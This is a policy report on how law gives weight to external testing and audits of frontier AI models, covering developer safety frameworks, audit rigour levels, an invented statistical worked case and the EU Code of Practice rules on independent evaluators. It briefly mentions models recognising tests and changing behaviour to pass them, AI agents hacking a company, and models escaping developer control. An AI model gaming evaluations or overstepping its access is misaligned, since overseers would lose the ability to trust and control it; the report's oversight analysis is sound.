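# Legal provisions giving external assessment formal weight in frontier AI oversight

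## Who tests a frontier AI model, who decides on its release, and how to read the rules

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes them as the most capable foundation models, a class of models that take large amounts of data and computing power to produce and can be used in many different applications. Its examples from March 2025 include OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as frontier only while its performance is no more than a year behind the best available, and all three models have since fallen outside that definition. Legislators tend to define frontier models by a quantity that the developer knows before anyone has tested the model, usually the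 number of arithmetic operations used to train it.

The abilities that make such models useful also make some of them dangerous. A model that can help a student with a difficult laboratory procedure can also help a would-be poisoner, and one that finds flaws in software can help both attackers and defenders. Developers therefore test their models before release, and some let outsiders test them too. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the usual method, in which researchers give the system a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, sometimes to measure what it can do and sometimes to find problematic behaviour such as lying. A developer that dislikes the results may add safeguards, disclose the problem or postpone the release. The law determines whether the developer must do any of these things and whether anyone else can overrule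 its reading of the results.

### Safety frameworks and risk thresholds

A safety framework is a document in which a developer sets out its risk thresholds, its tests, the safeguards it would add and who in the company decides. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and several others have one. The core of the framework is the risk thresholds, which are levels of capability or risk at which the developer commits to adding safeguards or holding back. Unless a law backs the framework, these commitments are only the developer's promises.

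OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is fairly typical. OpenAI tracks three areas (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI to speed up AI research) and sets two thresholds in each, High and Critical. A model reaches High in biology if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to create known biological or chemical threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and "counterfactual" means compared with what such a person could do with the tools of 2021. OpenAI may then deploy the model only with safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk. A model that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new pathogen would reach Critical. At that level OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, and commits to halting further development until it has specified them.

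Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective 8 July 2026, sets a comparable threshold for models that can "significantly help" people with a background such as an undergraduate science degree to make and deploy such weapons. Neither company quantifies these words, so somebody has to judge how much help is meaningful or significant.

Risk thresholds are easy to confuse with the thresholds that determine whom a law covers. Bommasani and colleagues discuss coverage thresholds, which could be based on training compute or number of users, and call them imperfect but necessary. A model trained with more than 10^26 operations may fall under a statute and still be harmless, because the operation count triggers legal duties without establishing whether the model poses biology or hacking risks.

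### Testing the model and checking the company

In this report, external assessment means any examination of a model or of a developer's safety practices by someone outside the developer. It takes two forms. In an external evaluation, an outside body tests the model itself to measure what it can do or how it behaves. An audit is an outside check of whether the developer has followed the law, a standard or its own stated procedures.

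Anthropic, for example, commissions an audit about once a year, in which a third party reviews whether the company kept to the main procedural commitments of its policy. The review is to "focus on procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so the reviewer would check whether a risk report reached the board but not whether the model can help someone grow a pathogen. By contrast, SecureBio, a nonprofit that measures the biology capabilities of models, tested OpenAI's Astra model before release and did not check OpenAI's paperwork.

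An audit of a developer's procedure and an evaluation of its model can give opposite results. A developer can pass the audit by following its procedure exactly and still draw the wrong conclusion about its model. It can also skip half the procedure and release a harmless model. People in the field use the two terms more loosely, which matters when reading a statute. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for the analysis of companies as well as models, and their "audit" includes tests on the model. A law that requires an "audit" may or may not require tests on the model, depending on how it words the duty.

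External evaluations provide useful evidence, but their results are hard to interpret. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that results hold outside the specific settings of the test. Evaluators also worry that models increasingly recognise a test and change their behaviour to pass it. Testers may also miss a capability because they did not try hard enough or cleverly enough, which is why OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. Conrad Stosz, who chairs an industry group of evaluators, still ranks evaluation results among the best evidence that the industry has about the safety of its systems. That seems right, but someone still has to decide what to conclude from them.

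### Three decisions between a test and a release

It helps to keep three decisions apart:

- where the risk threshold lies;
- whether a given model has crossed it, which this reference calls the threshold judgment;
- whether the model goes out.

When no law applies, the developer makes all three.

OpenAI and Anthropic each wrote their own thresholds. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body whose members the company's leadership appoints, approves the descriptions of possible harm on which the thresholds are based. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside management. The companies can also revise their own rules. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. The first of these replaced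 an earlier commitment to bring the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level regardless of what competitors did. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says that it cannot commit to the latter unilaterally. It argues that if one careful developer paused, the least careful might set the pace. That argument may be persuasive, but Anthropic itself decided to replace the commitment.

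OpenAI says it decides whether a model has crossed a capability threshold by a holistic judgment on all the available evidence, including how sound the tests were, and does not rely on test scores alone. Before deployment, it runs automated tests with "indicative thresholds", scores suggesting that a model may have reached a capability level. The scores go into a report to the Safety Advisory Group, which can find the threshold crossed, find it not crossed or ask for deeper research. Such research can include outside evaluations. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes another developer's framework, which places a model at the critical level "if we assess that it would uniquely enable execution of a threat scenario", so the company that defines the threshold also assesses whether a model has reached it.

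In August 2026, for example, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The disclosure went against OpenAI's own interest, which counts in favour of the system. But OpenAI itself set the threshold, interpreted the evidence and chose to disclose it.

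At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designee decides whether to release a model and accepts the remaining risk. The Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations, and leadership can act without it. A board committee can review the decision, and the full board can reverse it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the policy's "ultimate determination" on the risk assessment and any deployment plans. The board and the Trust must also approve the risk report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors pose the same risks anyway.

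Crossing a threshold does not by itself prevent a model's release. OpenAI can release a model at High once it judges the safeguards sufficient. A release is therefore not necessarily a breach just because an evaluator found that the model crossed the threshold, nor is it proof that nobody found anything.

Brundage and colleagues see a structural conflict of interest in leaving these decisions to developers, because the same firm pursues speed and market position while deciding when its product is too risky, and safety teams feel pressure to sign off early. Anthropic partly agrees. It writes that its recommendations would probably work best if third parties determined which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and which of those arguments are adequate. The argument for leaving the judgment with developers is that they know more about the model. They have the training records,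 the model's internals and months of experience with it, whereas most outside evaluators, by Brundage and colleagues' count at the end of 2025, had the same access as an ordinary user. An outsider with a few days to test the model is not obviously the better judge. This is a real difficulty, but it supports giving outsiders better access at least as much as it supports leaving the judgment with developers.

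### Five questions to put to any rule

Formal weight is any legal consequence that a rule attaches to an external assessment, from a duty to mention the assessment up to a bar on releasing the model. The following questions, written for this report, help determine how much weight a rule gives an assessment.

1. Must an external assessment take place?
2. Who chooses, pays and equips the assessor?
3. Who receives the findings?
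4. Must the developer answer them?
5. What follows in law if assessor and developer disagree?

Current voluntary practice gives a baseline for each.

Whether an outside assessment must happen depends on what triggers it. OpenAI brings in outside evaluators if it deems that a deployment warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". Anthropic's commitment is narrower. It requires a full external review of a risk report if the report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded can automate AI research and the public version omits too much for an outside reader to judge the report. The Trust can also request a review. At both companies, the duty to bring in an outsider depends mostly on the company's own judgment. Statutes can have the same flaw, so each is worth checking for it. In September 2026, executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed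 a White House accord that includes work with an independent auditor or evaluator. The accord is voluntary, and its single page does not specify how the reviews should work, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*.

Requiring assessment by law also has problems. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, argues in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that organisations which undergo an assessment only because the law requires it tend to do the minimum. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of the California Assembly, shares that worry but argues that strong requirements stop companies from testing for show. O'Shaughnessy may be right about weak duties and Bauer-Kahan about strong ones.

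A lab can influence an evaluator's results without anyone falsifying them if it chooses the evaluator, pays it or supplies its equipment. Today the labs choose their evaluators. Bauer-Kahan told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators talk about being careful because they want the companies to let them back in. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will directly pay Accenture, the consulting firm whose staff it is bringing inside the company as evaluators, while it discusses pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funds. Accenture also has a separate business with Anthropic, promoting its AI tools to other firms. Even evaluators who take no fees depend on the labs' goodwill. METR, a prominent evaluation nonprofit, has disclosed that free computing power and access to unreleased models give it reasons to stay on good terms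 with the labs. One remedy is a shared fund that companies and governments pay into, so that no lab pays its own evaluator. Another is independence rules for auditors, which California has begun to write.

An external evaluator needs time, information and the right version of the model. According to SecureBio's disclosure on Astra, which NPR describes, OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days. SecureBio cut the scope of its work to fit, then received only four. According to AEF-1, the voluntary standard SecureBio follows, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. If a rule requires an external evaluation but lets the developer set the timetable, the evaluator may therefore get only a fifth of the time it needs.

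The findings may go to the developer alone, to a regulator or to everyone. Current contracts can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent, according to one that Reuters saw. OpenAI says it redacts confidential material but does not seek approval over full reports. Anthropic says it reserves the right to approve reports from evaluators that are new to it, but lets established ones decide what to publish. But the same facts can be both trade secrets and evidence of risk. When METR and Redwood Research investigated how OpenAI's agents came to hack the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI redacted nonpublic information from their report. The two groups stood by their findings and said that, apart from those redactions, nothing important to their conclusions had been removed. They also acknowledged that fear of deterring developers from inviting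 outsiders in future had influenced their drafting and editing. A regulator with a right to the unredacted text could at least see what had been withheld from the public.

A duty to respond to external reviewers is easy to impose and more useful than it may seem, because it puts the developer's reasons in writing, and a regulator or court can later assess them. Anthropic asks its external reviewers to state publicly where they disagree with its key claims, but does not commit to replying. Brundage and colleagues propose that the audit record include, where appropriate, the company's objections and how the auditor handled them.

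The formal weight of an external assessment depends mostly on what happens when the assessor and the developer disagree. A rule may attach no consequence to the disagreement, require the developer to disclose or justify its choice, or let a regulator intervene. The strongest option is a licensing requirement, which makes release unlawful without a public authority's permission. In the voluntary arrangements just described, the only consequence is reputational. A rule can set demanding requirements for access, independence and publication without changing who makes the threshold judgment.

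### How rigorous an assessment is, and what authority it has

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, for audits of frontier developers. At higher levels, the auditor takes less on trust. The levels do not specify who tests a model or who decides on its release.

| Level | Time and access | What it can catch | What it would miss | Rough cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
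| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; use of several model versions through an interface, some internal information | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in documents | Capabilities that take sophisticated effort to draw out; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to model internals, internal records, staff interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas sampled | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
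| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models, authority to examine anything | Most concealment; major hidden training runs | Collusion between several parties; tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Evasion techniques that nobody has yet thought of | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

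The costs are rough estimates. Brundage and colleagues gave the dates in January 2026, assuming early investment. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They name METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its own models as one of the first AAL-1 audits.

A level in the proposal "describes how confident the auditor is in their conclusions". It does not determine who has to act on them, so an audit's rigour is independent of its authority. An auditor could spend three years inside a company at AAL-3 and conclude with high confidence that its safeguards are very poor, yet the company could release its next model the following morning if no rule gave that conclusion any effect. A two-week test at AAL-1 is shallow and might well be wrong, but it would be decisive if a legislature forbade the release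 of any model that failed it. The proposal comes closest to addressing authority at AAL-4, where it describes government involvement as likely to be necessary for legitimacy, enforcement and access to national security information, but even there the level measures only the auditor's confidence.

It would be sensible for lawmakers to attach heavier consequences to better-founded findings, but the levels themselves do not ensure this.

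### A worked case

The following case is invented. No real company, model or trial lies behind it.

A developer with a turnover of €2 billion has trained a model with 3×10^26 operations. Both figures are high enough for the state laws on frontier AI to apply. The developer's safety framework has a biology threshold, much like the ones above, based on whether the model gives novices real help. The developer runs its own trial with a proxy task, a harmless laboratory exercise that requires some of the skills needed to make a weapon. The task is completed by 12 of 60 novices with the model and 9 of 60 without it. An external evaluator then runs a trial on a version with fewer safeguards, in which 24 of 60 succeed with the model and 9 of 60 without it. The evaluator declares the threshold crossed. The developer replies that the evaluator chose its participants badly, judges that the threshold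 has not been crossed, and wants to release the model.

| Trial | With the model | Without | Difference | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 12 of 60 (20%) | 9 of 60 (15%) | 5 points | −9 to +19 points |
| Evaluator | 24 of 60 (40%) | 9 of 60 (15%) | 25 points | +10 to +40 points |

The intervals use the standard approximation for the difference between two proportions and assume that each trial assigned participants at random. For the developer, the standard error is √(0.20×0.80/60 + 0.15×0.85/60), or about 6.9 percentage points, and the interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the 5-point difference.

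The evaluator's result shows that the model helped people with the task in that setting, with that version. Chance alone would produce so large a gap only about twice in a thousand trials. The developer's statement that it "found no significant effect" is true but gives almost no information, because the result is compatible both with a model that gives no help and with one that raises the success rate by 19 percentage points. The developer would have needed roughly 900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 15% to 20%.

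The trials may not conflict. Their measured benefits differ by 20 points, but the 95% interval for that difference runs from just below zero to about 40. A true benefit of 15 points, for example, would fit both sets of data.

The numbers give little support to the complaint about participants. If the evaluator had recruited unusually able people, they would probably have done better without the model too, but they scored 15%, the same as the developer's group. The complaint could still be right for two reasons. With only 60 people, a score of 15% is consistent with an underlying rate anywhere from about 8% to 26%, so the groups could differ considerably without the difference appearing in their scores. The evaluator's participants might also have been better at getting answers out of chatbots, which would have helped them only when they had the model.

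The version tested also matters. OpenAI runs capability tests on a version that almost never refuses for safety reasons, to approximate what a determined attacker could extract. On that approach, the evaluator's 40% is better evidence of whether the model has crossed the threshold. The developer's 20% is more relevant to what a member of the public could do with the released product, and so to whether the safeguards are good enough for release. The developer could accept that the model has crossed the threshold and still defend the release by pointing to its safeguards, but it would need a better trial than this one.

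Reanalyzing the data cannot settle what the threshold means. Performing well on a proxy task is not the same as being able to build a weapon, and the developer's framework does not state how large a rise counts as real help. Even if it had set the threshold at 15 points on this task, the evaluator's best estimate would be above the threshold, but its interval would extend below it. An AAL-2 audit includes reproducing some of a company's internal tests. Repeating the test with the same version of the model and the same recruitment for both teams would narrow the dispute considerably, but someone would still have to decide whether the result counted as real help.

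Where no law applies, that someone is the developer. It had no duty to invite the evaluator and has no duty to respond to the finding. It may have a contract that limits what the evaluator can publish, and it can release the model the day after it receives the finding.

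## When the EU code of practice requires an external evaluation

In the European Union, the developer in the worked case might have had to invite the evaluator, depending on whether it had signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The code is a voluntary set of commitments that accompanies the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Unlike the Act, the code requires external evaluation of most new frontier models.

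The Act's strictest duties for AI models fall on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". A provider is roughly a developer that puts a model on the EU market. A systemic risk is specific to the most capable models and could cause serious, large-scale harm. Article 51 presumes a model belongs in this class if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws.

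Article 55 requires providers of these models to evaluate them with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. Providers must also conduct and document adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The full wording, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, does not specify who must run the tests. The Act comes closest to addressing this in a recital, one of the numbered explanations that precede the articles of an EU law and create no duties. The European Commission's *Recital 114* page describes testing "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing", which presents in-house testing as an acceptable alternative.

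A provider that tested its model well with its own staff would probably comply with Article 55. The phrase "state of the art" in that article describes the protocols and tools, not the people who use them, and the recital also suggests that outside testing is not required. One could argue that outside testing has itself become part of the state of the art, and this argument has some force now that several leading developers invite outside testers. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself, but this power does not oblige the provider to find an outside tester.

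### Who has signed, and what the others must show

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* has three chapters: Transparency, Copyright, and Safety and Security. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues drafted the Safety and Security chapter, which applies only to models with systemic risk. The code was published on 10 July 2025. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, then confirmed that it was an adequate way for providers to show compliance with the AI Act.

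Even if the code is "adequate", the Commission could find that a provider had kept every commitment and still broken the Act, because the chapter's objectives state that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". It also seems possible for a signatory to break its commitment by skipping an external evaluation and still comply with the Act. The commitment is voluntary, and a good in-house evaluation might satisfy the binding duty in Article 55. Signing matters mostly because the Commission's July 2025 guidelines say that it will focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they keep to the code (European Commission, 2025).

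On 9 September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. It listed xAI separately, as a signatory of only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta and DeepSeek were on neither list. Meta had refused to sign in July 2025, citing legal ambiguities and obligations it considered too broad, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI to sign EU's AI code of practice*.

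Probably not all 21 signatories have accepted the duty to bring in outside evaluators. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Safety and Security chapter is optional for providers that neither develop a model with systemic risk nor intend to. The list of signatories does not show which of the smaller companies accepted that chapter. The few companies that make frontier models matter most, and the leading American ones except Meta have signed.

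A provider that stays outside the code still has to satisfy Article 55. In its guidelines, the Commission expects such a provider to report its measures to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and to explain how those measures ensure compliance. The provider can do this with, for example, a gap analysis that compares its measures with those in the code. The Commission also warns that the provider may receive more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office will know less about how the provider works.

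A company that has not signed the code would still have to justify omitting an external evaluation that the code requires. If Meta, for example, tested a new model only in-house, its gap analysis would show the missing external evaluation, and Meta would have to explain why its own tests were enough. It could cite recital 114 in support. The Commission could find the explanation unconvincing on the facts, but could not reject it simply because no outside evaluator was involved.

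This arrangement may not last. The guidelines describe the code as a temporary tool until European standards bodies produce harmonised standards. Following those standards would give providers a presumption of conformity, which the code does not offer. The Commission can also approve a code by an implementing act, a binding measure that would give it general validity across the EU. Either step could give external evaluation more weight or drop it, depending on the text.

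According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### What signatories promise

The main provision, Appendix 3.5 of the Safety and Security chapter, requires a signatory to ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test the model, in addition to running its own tests. This external testing is part of the full risk assessment that a signatory must complete before it puts a model on the market. A signatory must repeat that assessment when something seriously undermines its case that the risks are acceptable, but it can reuse the parts that still hold.

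The duty applies risk by risk. Every signatory has to consider at least four systemic risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of human control over a model;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour.

The requirement for external evaluation applies to each risk separately, so having biologists test a model does not cover cyberattacks. A developer may need several evaluators, since few organisations are expert in all four fields. The exemptions also apply risk by risk, so a model might need outside testing for cyberattacks but not for manipulation.

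During development, signatories run "lighter-touch" evaluations at set points, which do not have to meet the standards of Appendix 3 or involve outsiders. A developer could therefore use a powerful model internally for months before an outsider tests it, as long as it does not put the model on the market and its own lighter tests do not prompt a full assessment. Some risks, such as a model escaping its developer's control, may be greatest during this internal use.

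The code requires much less outside checking of the company than of the model. Signatories assess their own compliance with their safety frameworks at least every 12 months, and they need outside security reviews only if their internal expertise is inadequate. The code also mentions external assurance of risk management "as appropriate", which falls short of a regular audit. By contrast, strong in-house expertise does not exempt a signatory from the external model evaluations in Appendix 3.5. This commitment is much stronger than the one in OpenAI's own framework, which applies only when OpenAI sees a need.

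### Who counts as a qualified, independent evaluator

An evaluator needs significant expertise in the risk in question, and skill and experience in testing models. It must also have suitable information security and agree to protect any confidential commercial information it needs. For evaluation teams in general, Samwald and colleagues suggest optional indicators of expertise, such as a relevant PhD, a published and widely used test, or three years' work in the field. The developer chooses the evaluator and judges its qualifications, but must explain the choice to the AI Office.

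The glossary defines "independent external" as a person or organisation with "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the signatory, its subsidiaries or its associates. The evaluator must also reach its conclusions free from the signatory's control, and contracts and conflict-of-interest policies should protect that freedom.

"Financial" dependence is more naturally read as relying on the developer to stay in business than as accepting any payment from it. The second reading seems too strict, because developers could never pay evaluators and only governments, charities and volunteers would qualify. The code itself also obliges developers to give evaluators computing power, and an evaluator can hardly lose its independence by accepting it. But the definition gives no figure, so it is unclear whether an evaluator that earned a third of its income from one lab would qualify.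 A consulting firm with a separate business promoting the lab's products would be harder to defend as independent, even if the evaluation fee were small.

### Access, time and computing power

External evaluators are entitled to the resources that Appendix 3.4 sets out for evaluation teams. The most important is access to the model version with the fewest safeguards, such as a "helpful-only" version trained to follow instructions without refusing dangerous ones.

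Where appropriate, evaluators should also get more technical access, which can include the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) and its activations (the internal numbers it computes along the way). They should receive relevant information about training data, the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) and earlier test results. They also need enough computing power for long and repeated runs, and engineering help to catch software faults or refusals that would make the model look less capable than it is.

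The time allowed for an evaluation must suit the risk and the method. Samwald and colleagues give the example of at least 20 business days for most risks and methods, which covers designing or adapting the tests, debugging them, running them and analysing the results. Because this figure is an example, it is a reference point and not a fixed minimum. A team rerunning a ready-made set of questions may need less time, while a trial with human volunteers, like those in the worked case, could easily need more.

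Nearly all of these entitlements carry the words "adequate" or "appropriate", which a developer under pressure might read loosely. The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, so a tight release schedule does not justify giving an evaluator less. Appendix 3.2 also requires tests to draw out at least as much from the model as the relevant attackers could. A developer that withheld the least restricted version would have trouble showing that the evaluator had met this standard. Security is a better reason for limiting access, and the code allows for it, including through background checks on outsiders who might reach the parameters of an unreleased model.

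Signatories may not store or analyse the model's inputs or outputs from an external evaluation without the evaluators' express permission. Otherwise a developer could study the test and adjust the model to do well on it.

SecureBio's four days with OpenAI's Astra fell far short of the code's example. Four days could have been enough to run an existing test, but SecureBio had to narrow its work to fit them. Under Appendix 3.4, the method and the risk should determine the time. This alone does not prove a breach, because OpenAI may have relied on other evaluators to meet its commitment on biology, or may have had good arguments that the narrower tests were sufficient. It would need such arguments if it relied on SecureBio's test.

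Brundage and colleagues found that, at the end of 2025, external evaluators normally had the same access as ordinary users. That access would rarely meet Appendix 3.4 either, because ordinary users do not get a version of the model with the safeguards removed. Not all the evaluations Brundage and colleagues counted fell under the code, and practice may have improved since. But a signatory that followed the industry's 2025 practice would often have involved outside evaluators, as the code requires, without giving them the access required by Appendix 3.4.

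### The exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models

A signatory needs no external evaluation for a given risk if, for that risk, the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, a "safe reference model". The exemption is sensible because developers release many small updates and cheaper variants, and good evaluators are scarce. Testing each variant from scratch would use up evaluators' time on models that pose no new danger.

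A reference model qualifies if it was on the market before the code appeared in July 2025, or if it has been through the full risk assessment, with its risks found acceptable and its report delivered to the AI Office. The developer must also know the reference model well, which is presumed if the developer made it, and must have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

Appendix 2.2 then sets three conditions for the new model:

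1. The developer does not reasonably foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant light-weight benchmarks, which are quick standard tests. The developer may disregard minor increases that do not materially increase the risk.
3. The developer knows of no difference in design, capabilities, behaviour or safeguards that could foreseeably make the risk materially greater, and has no other reasonable grounds to think that it is.

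The developer must leave a wide enough safety margin for uncertainty in applying the last two conditions, and must justify the exemption in its report to the AI Office.

These conditions are hard to meet for a new frontier model, since developers usually release one because it is more capable than the last, and benchmarks should show the improvement. The exemption can more easily cover a series of smaller releases. Appendix 2 does not require that an outsider ever tested the reference model, so an exempt model that goes through the rest of the assessment can become the reference model for exempting the next one.

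Suppose outsiders test Model A, and each of the next five models scores two points higher on a biology benchmark than the one before. The developer compares each model only with its predecessor and calls each rise minor. The fifth model then scores ten points higher than Model A, the last model outsiders tested. The safety margin should prevent this, and an alert AI Office would ask for a comparison with Model A. But the developer makes the initial comparison, and the code does not require it to use the last externally evaluated model as the baseline.

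Developers can also stretch the rule through their choice of benchmark. If two models both score 98% on an easy test, the result is little help in judging which is more dangerous. The code requires benchmarks that are at least state of the art, which should rule out the worst tests. The condition about known differences is weaker, because a developer that has not looked closely will know of fewer differences. The "reasonable grounds" wording helps guard against wilful blindness, but it is hard to enforce from outside.

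A reference model can also lose its status, for instance after new evidence of danger. A developer that relied on it then has six months to find another reference model or do the work it skipped, including the external evaluation. That is a long time in this field, and the exempt model may stay on the market meanwhile unless the developer concludes that its risks have become unacceptable.

### The exemption for a failed search

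The other exemption applies if the signatory fails to appoint qualified evaluators despite searching early and promptly notifying those it has identified. Samwald and colleagues give a public call open for 20 business days as an example of a search. The signatory must then account for the extra uncertainty from having no external evaluation when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

Some exemption of this kind is probably necessary. Few organisations can test whether a model helps people make biological weapons, and they might all be busy or refuse to work with a particular company. Without an exemption, a shortage of evaluators would block releases that may be safe.

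The condition is a failure to *appoint* evaluators, which is broader than a failure to find them. A developer might find three good evaluators and appoint none because they could not agree on terms. It could offer a fee that no serious organisation would accept, set security requirements that only a large company could meet, or insist on dates when evaluators are known to be busy. Appendix 3.5 does not mention pay or require reasonable terms. A call that offered four days of testing on the public version would be easier to challenge, since the code entitles evaluators to more than that. Otherwise, an honest search and a sham one could look much alike on paper, and the AI Office would need the developer's correspondence with evaluators to tell them apart.

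Appendix 3.5 also does not specify how large the allowance for the extra uncertainty must be. In the worked case, if the developer had found no evaluator, it would have had only its own trial, whose interval reached up to 19 percentage points. That interval accounts for chance but not for the possibility that the developer tested the wrong version or failed to draw out what the model could do, which are the errors an outsider is most likely to catch. A cautious developer would plan for a benefit of 19 points or more, but a less cautious one could note the missing evaluation in a sentence and keep its conclusion. Without a specified allowance, it would be difficult to prove that the less cautious developer had broken its commitment.

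AI Office guidance could settle many of these questions, since under the chapter's own terms signatories are to interpret it in line with such guidance. On 17 July 2026, the AI Office and signatories discussed monitoring models after release and the clauses that let a developer relax its safeguards because of competitors. The meeting summary in CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) does not mention external evaluation or its exemptions.

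### How the duty changed in drafting

The first draft of the code, from November 2024, was broader and vaguer. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* quotes its Sub-Measure 17.1, under which signatories would ensure "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" of models with systemic risk. The testers could include the AI Office and third parties, and they could also review evidence the developer had collected. The Decoder pointed out that the Act did not provide for such external checks, and the final code also went beyond the Act in this respect.

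The sub-measure contained neither of the two exemptions, but it left "sufficient" undefined and set no minimum for access or time, so a developer could have complied with a short test by a friendly expert. The final text defines independence, lists qualifications, entitles evaluators to resources and ties the duty to each risk. It also adds the two exemptions and no longer names the AI Office as a possible tester. That removal matters because a developer could hardly have claimed that nobody was available if the AI Office had always been an option. Under the final text, the AI Office offers only small and medium-sized companies help in finding a way to comply.

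In *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice*, Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies and civil society groups, welcomed the requirement and noted that it covered "some GPAI models" (general-purpose AI models). The requirement does cover only some models, but for frontier models the final version seems better than the first draft. Frontier models are the least likely to qualify for the exemption for similarly safe models, and their evaluators gain the most from a right to the least restricted version of the model. The main weakening since the first draft is the exemption for providers that search for a qualified evaluator and fail to find one.

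### Whether the worked case needed an evaluator

The model in the worked case took 3×10^26 operations to train, 30 times the figure at which the Act presumes systemic risk. If the developer signed the Safety and Security chapter and wants to release the model in the EU, it must address biological weapons, one of the four risks that apply to every signatory. It found an evaluator, so it cannot claim that its search failed. Unless it already has a safe reference model that scores as well on biology benchmarks, the code requires an external evaluation like the one it received.

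The evaluator tested a version of the model with fewer safeguards, but under the code it was entitled to the version with the fewest. If a less restricted version existed, the 25-point result may still understate what a determined attacker could get from the model. Twenty business days would be tight for recruiting 120 people, running the trial and analysing the results, so the developer should probably have allowed longer.

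The developer's own trial must also be scientifically rigorous under the code, whose glossary lists large enough samples and adequate statistical power as ways of showing this. By that standard, the developer's trial was far too small to support a claim that the model gives no help. The evaluator's groups were no larger, but its trial found a clear effect.

If the developer did not sign the code, it had no duty to invite the evaluator, but it would have to explain to the AI Office how its own testing satisfied Article 55. A small trial on a more heavily safeguarded version of the model would be weak support for that explanation.

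## How external findings enter the release decision under the EU code

Suppose the developer in the worked case has signed the Safety and Security chapter, and the evaluator tells it that the model crosses the biology threshold. The developer must use that finding in its own risk assessment, though it does not have to agree with the evaluator. It must also explain to the AI Office how the finding informed its decision and pass on the evaluator's report if one is available.

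These duties apply only to signatories. The Commission previously had the power to give the code general validity across the EU through an implementing act. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, has deleted that power.

### The developer writes the tiers

The code calls risk thresholds "systemic risk tiers" and leaves each signatory to define its own. Under Measure 4.1, the tiers must be measurable, be based on what models can do, and include at least one that the model has not reached. In its safety framework, the signatory describes and justifies how it will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable. It also outlines the safeguards it would need at each tier, so a model can reach a tier and still be released.

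The code requires measurable risk tiers but does not insist on a number, and it accepts qualitative risk estimates such as "moderate" or "critical". The threshold in the worked case refers to real help for novices and gives no figure. The word "measurable" ought to rule it out, but a developer could argue that experts applying a written scale are measuring something. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) criticises the code for giving too little guidance on how to turn requirements like measurable tiers into effective risk management.

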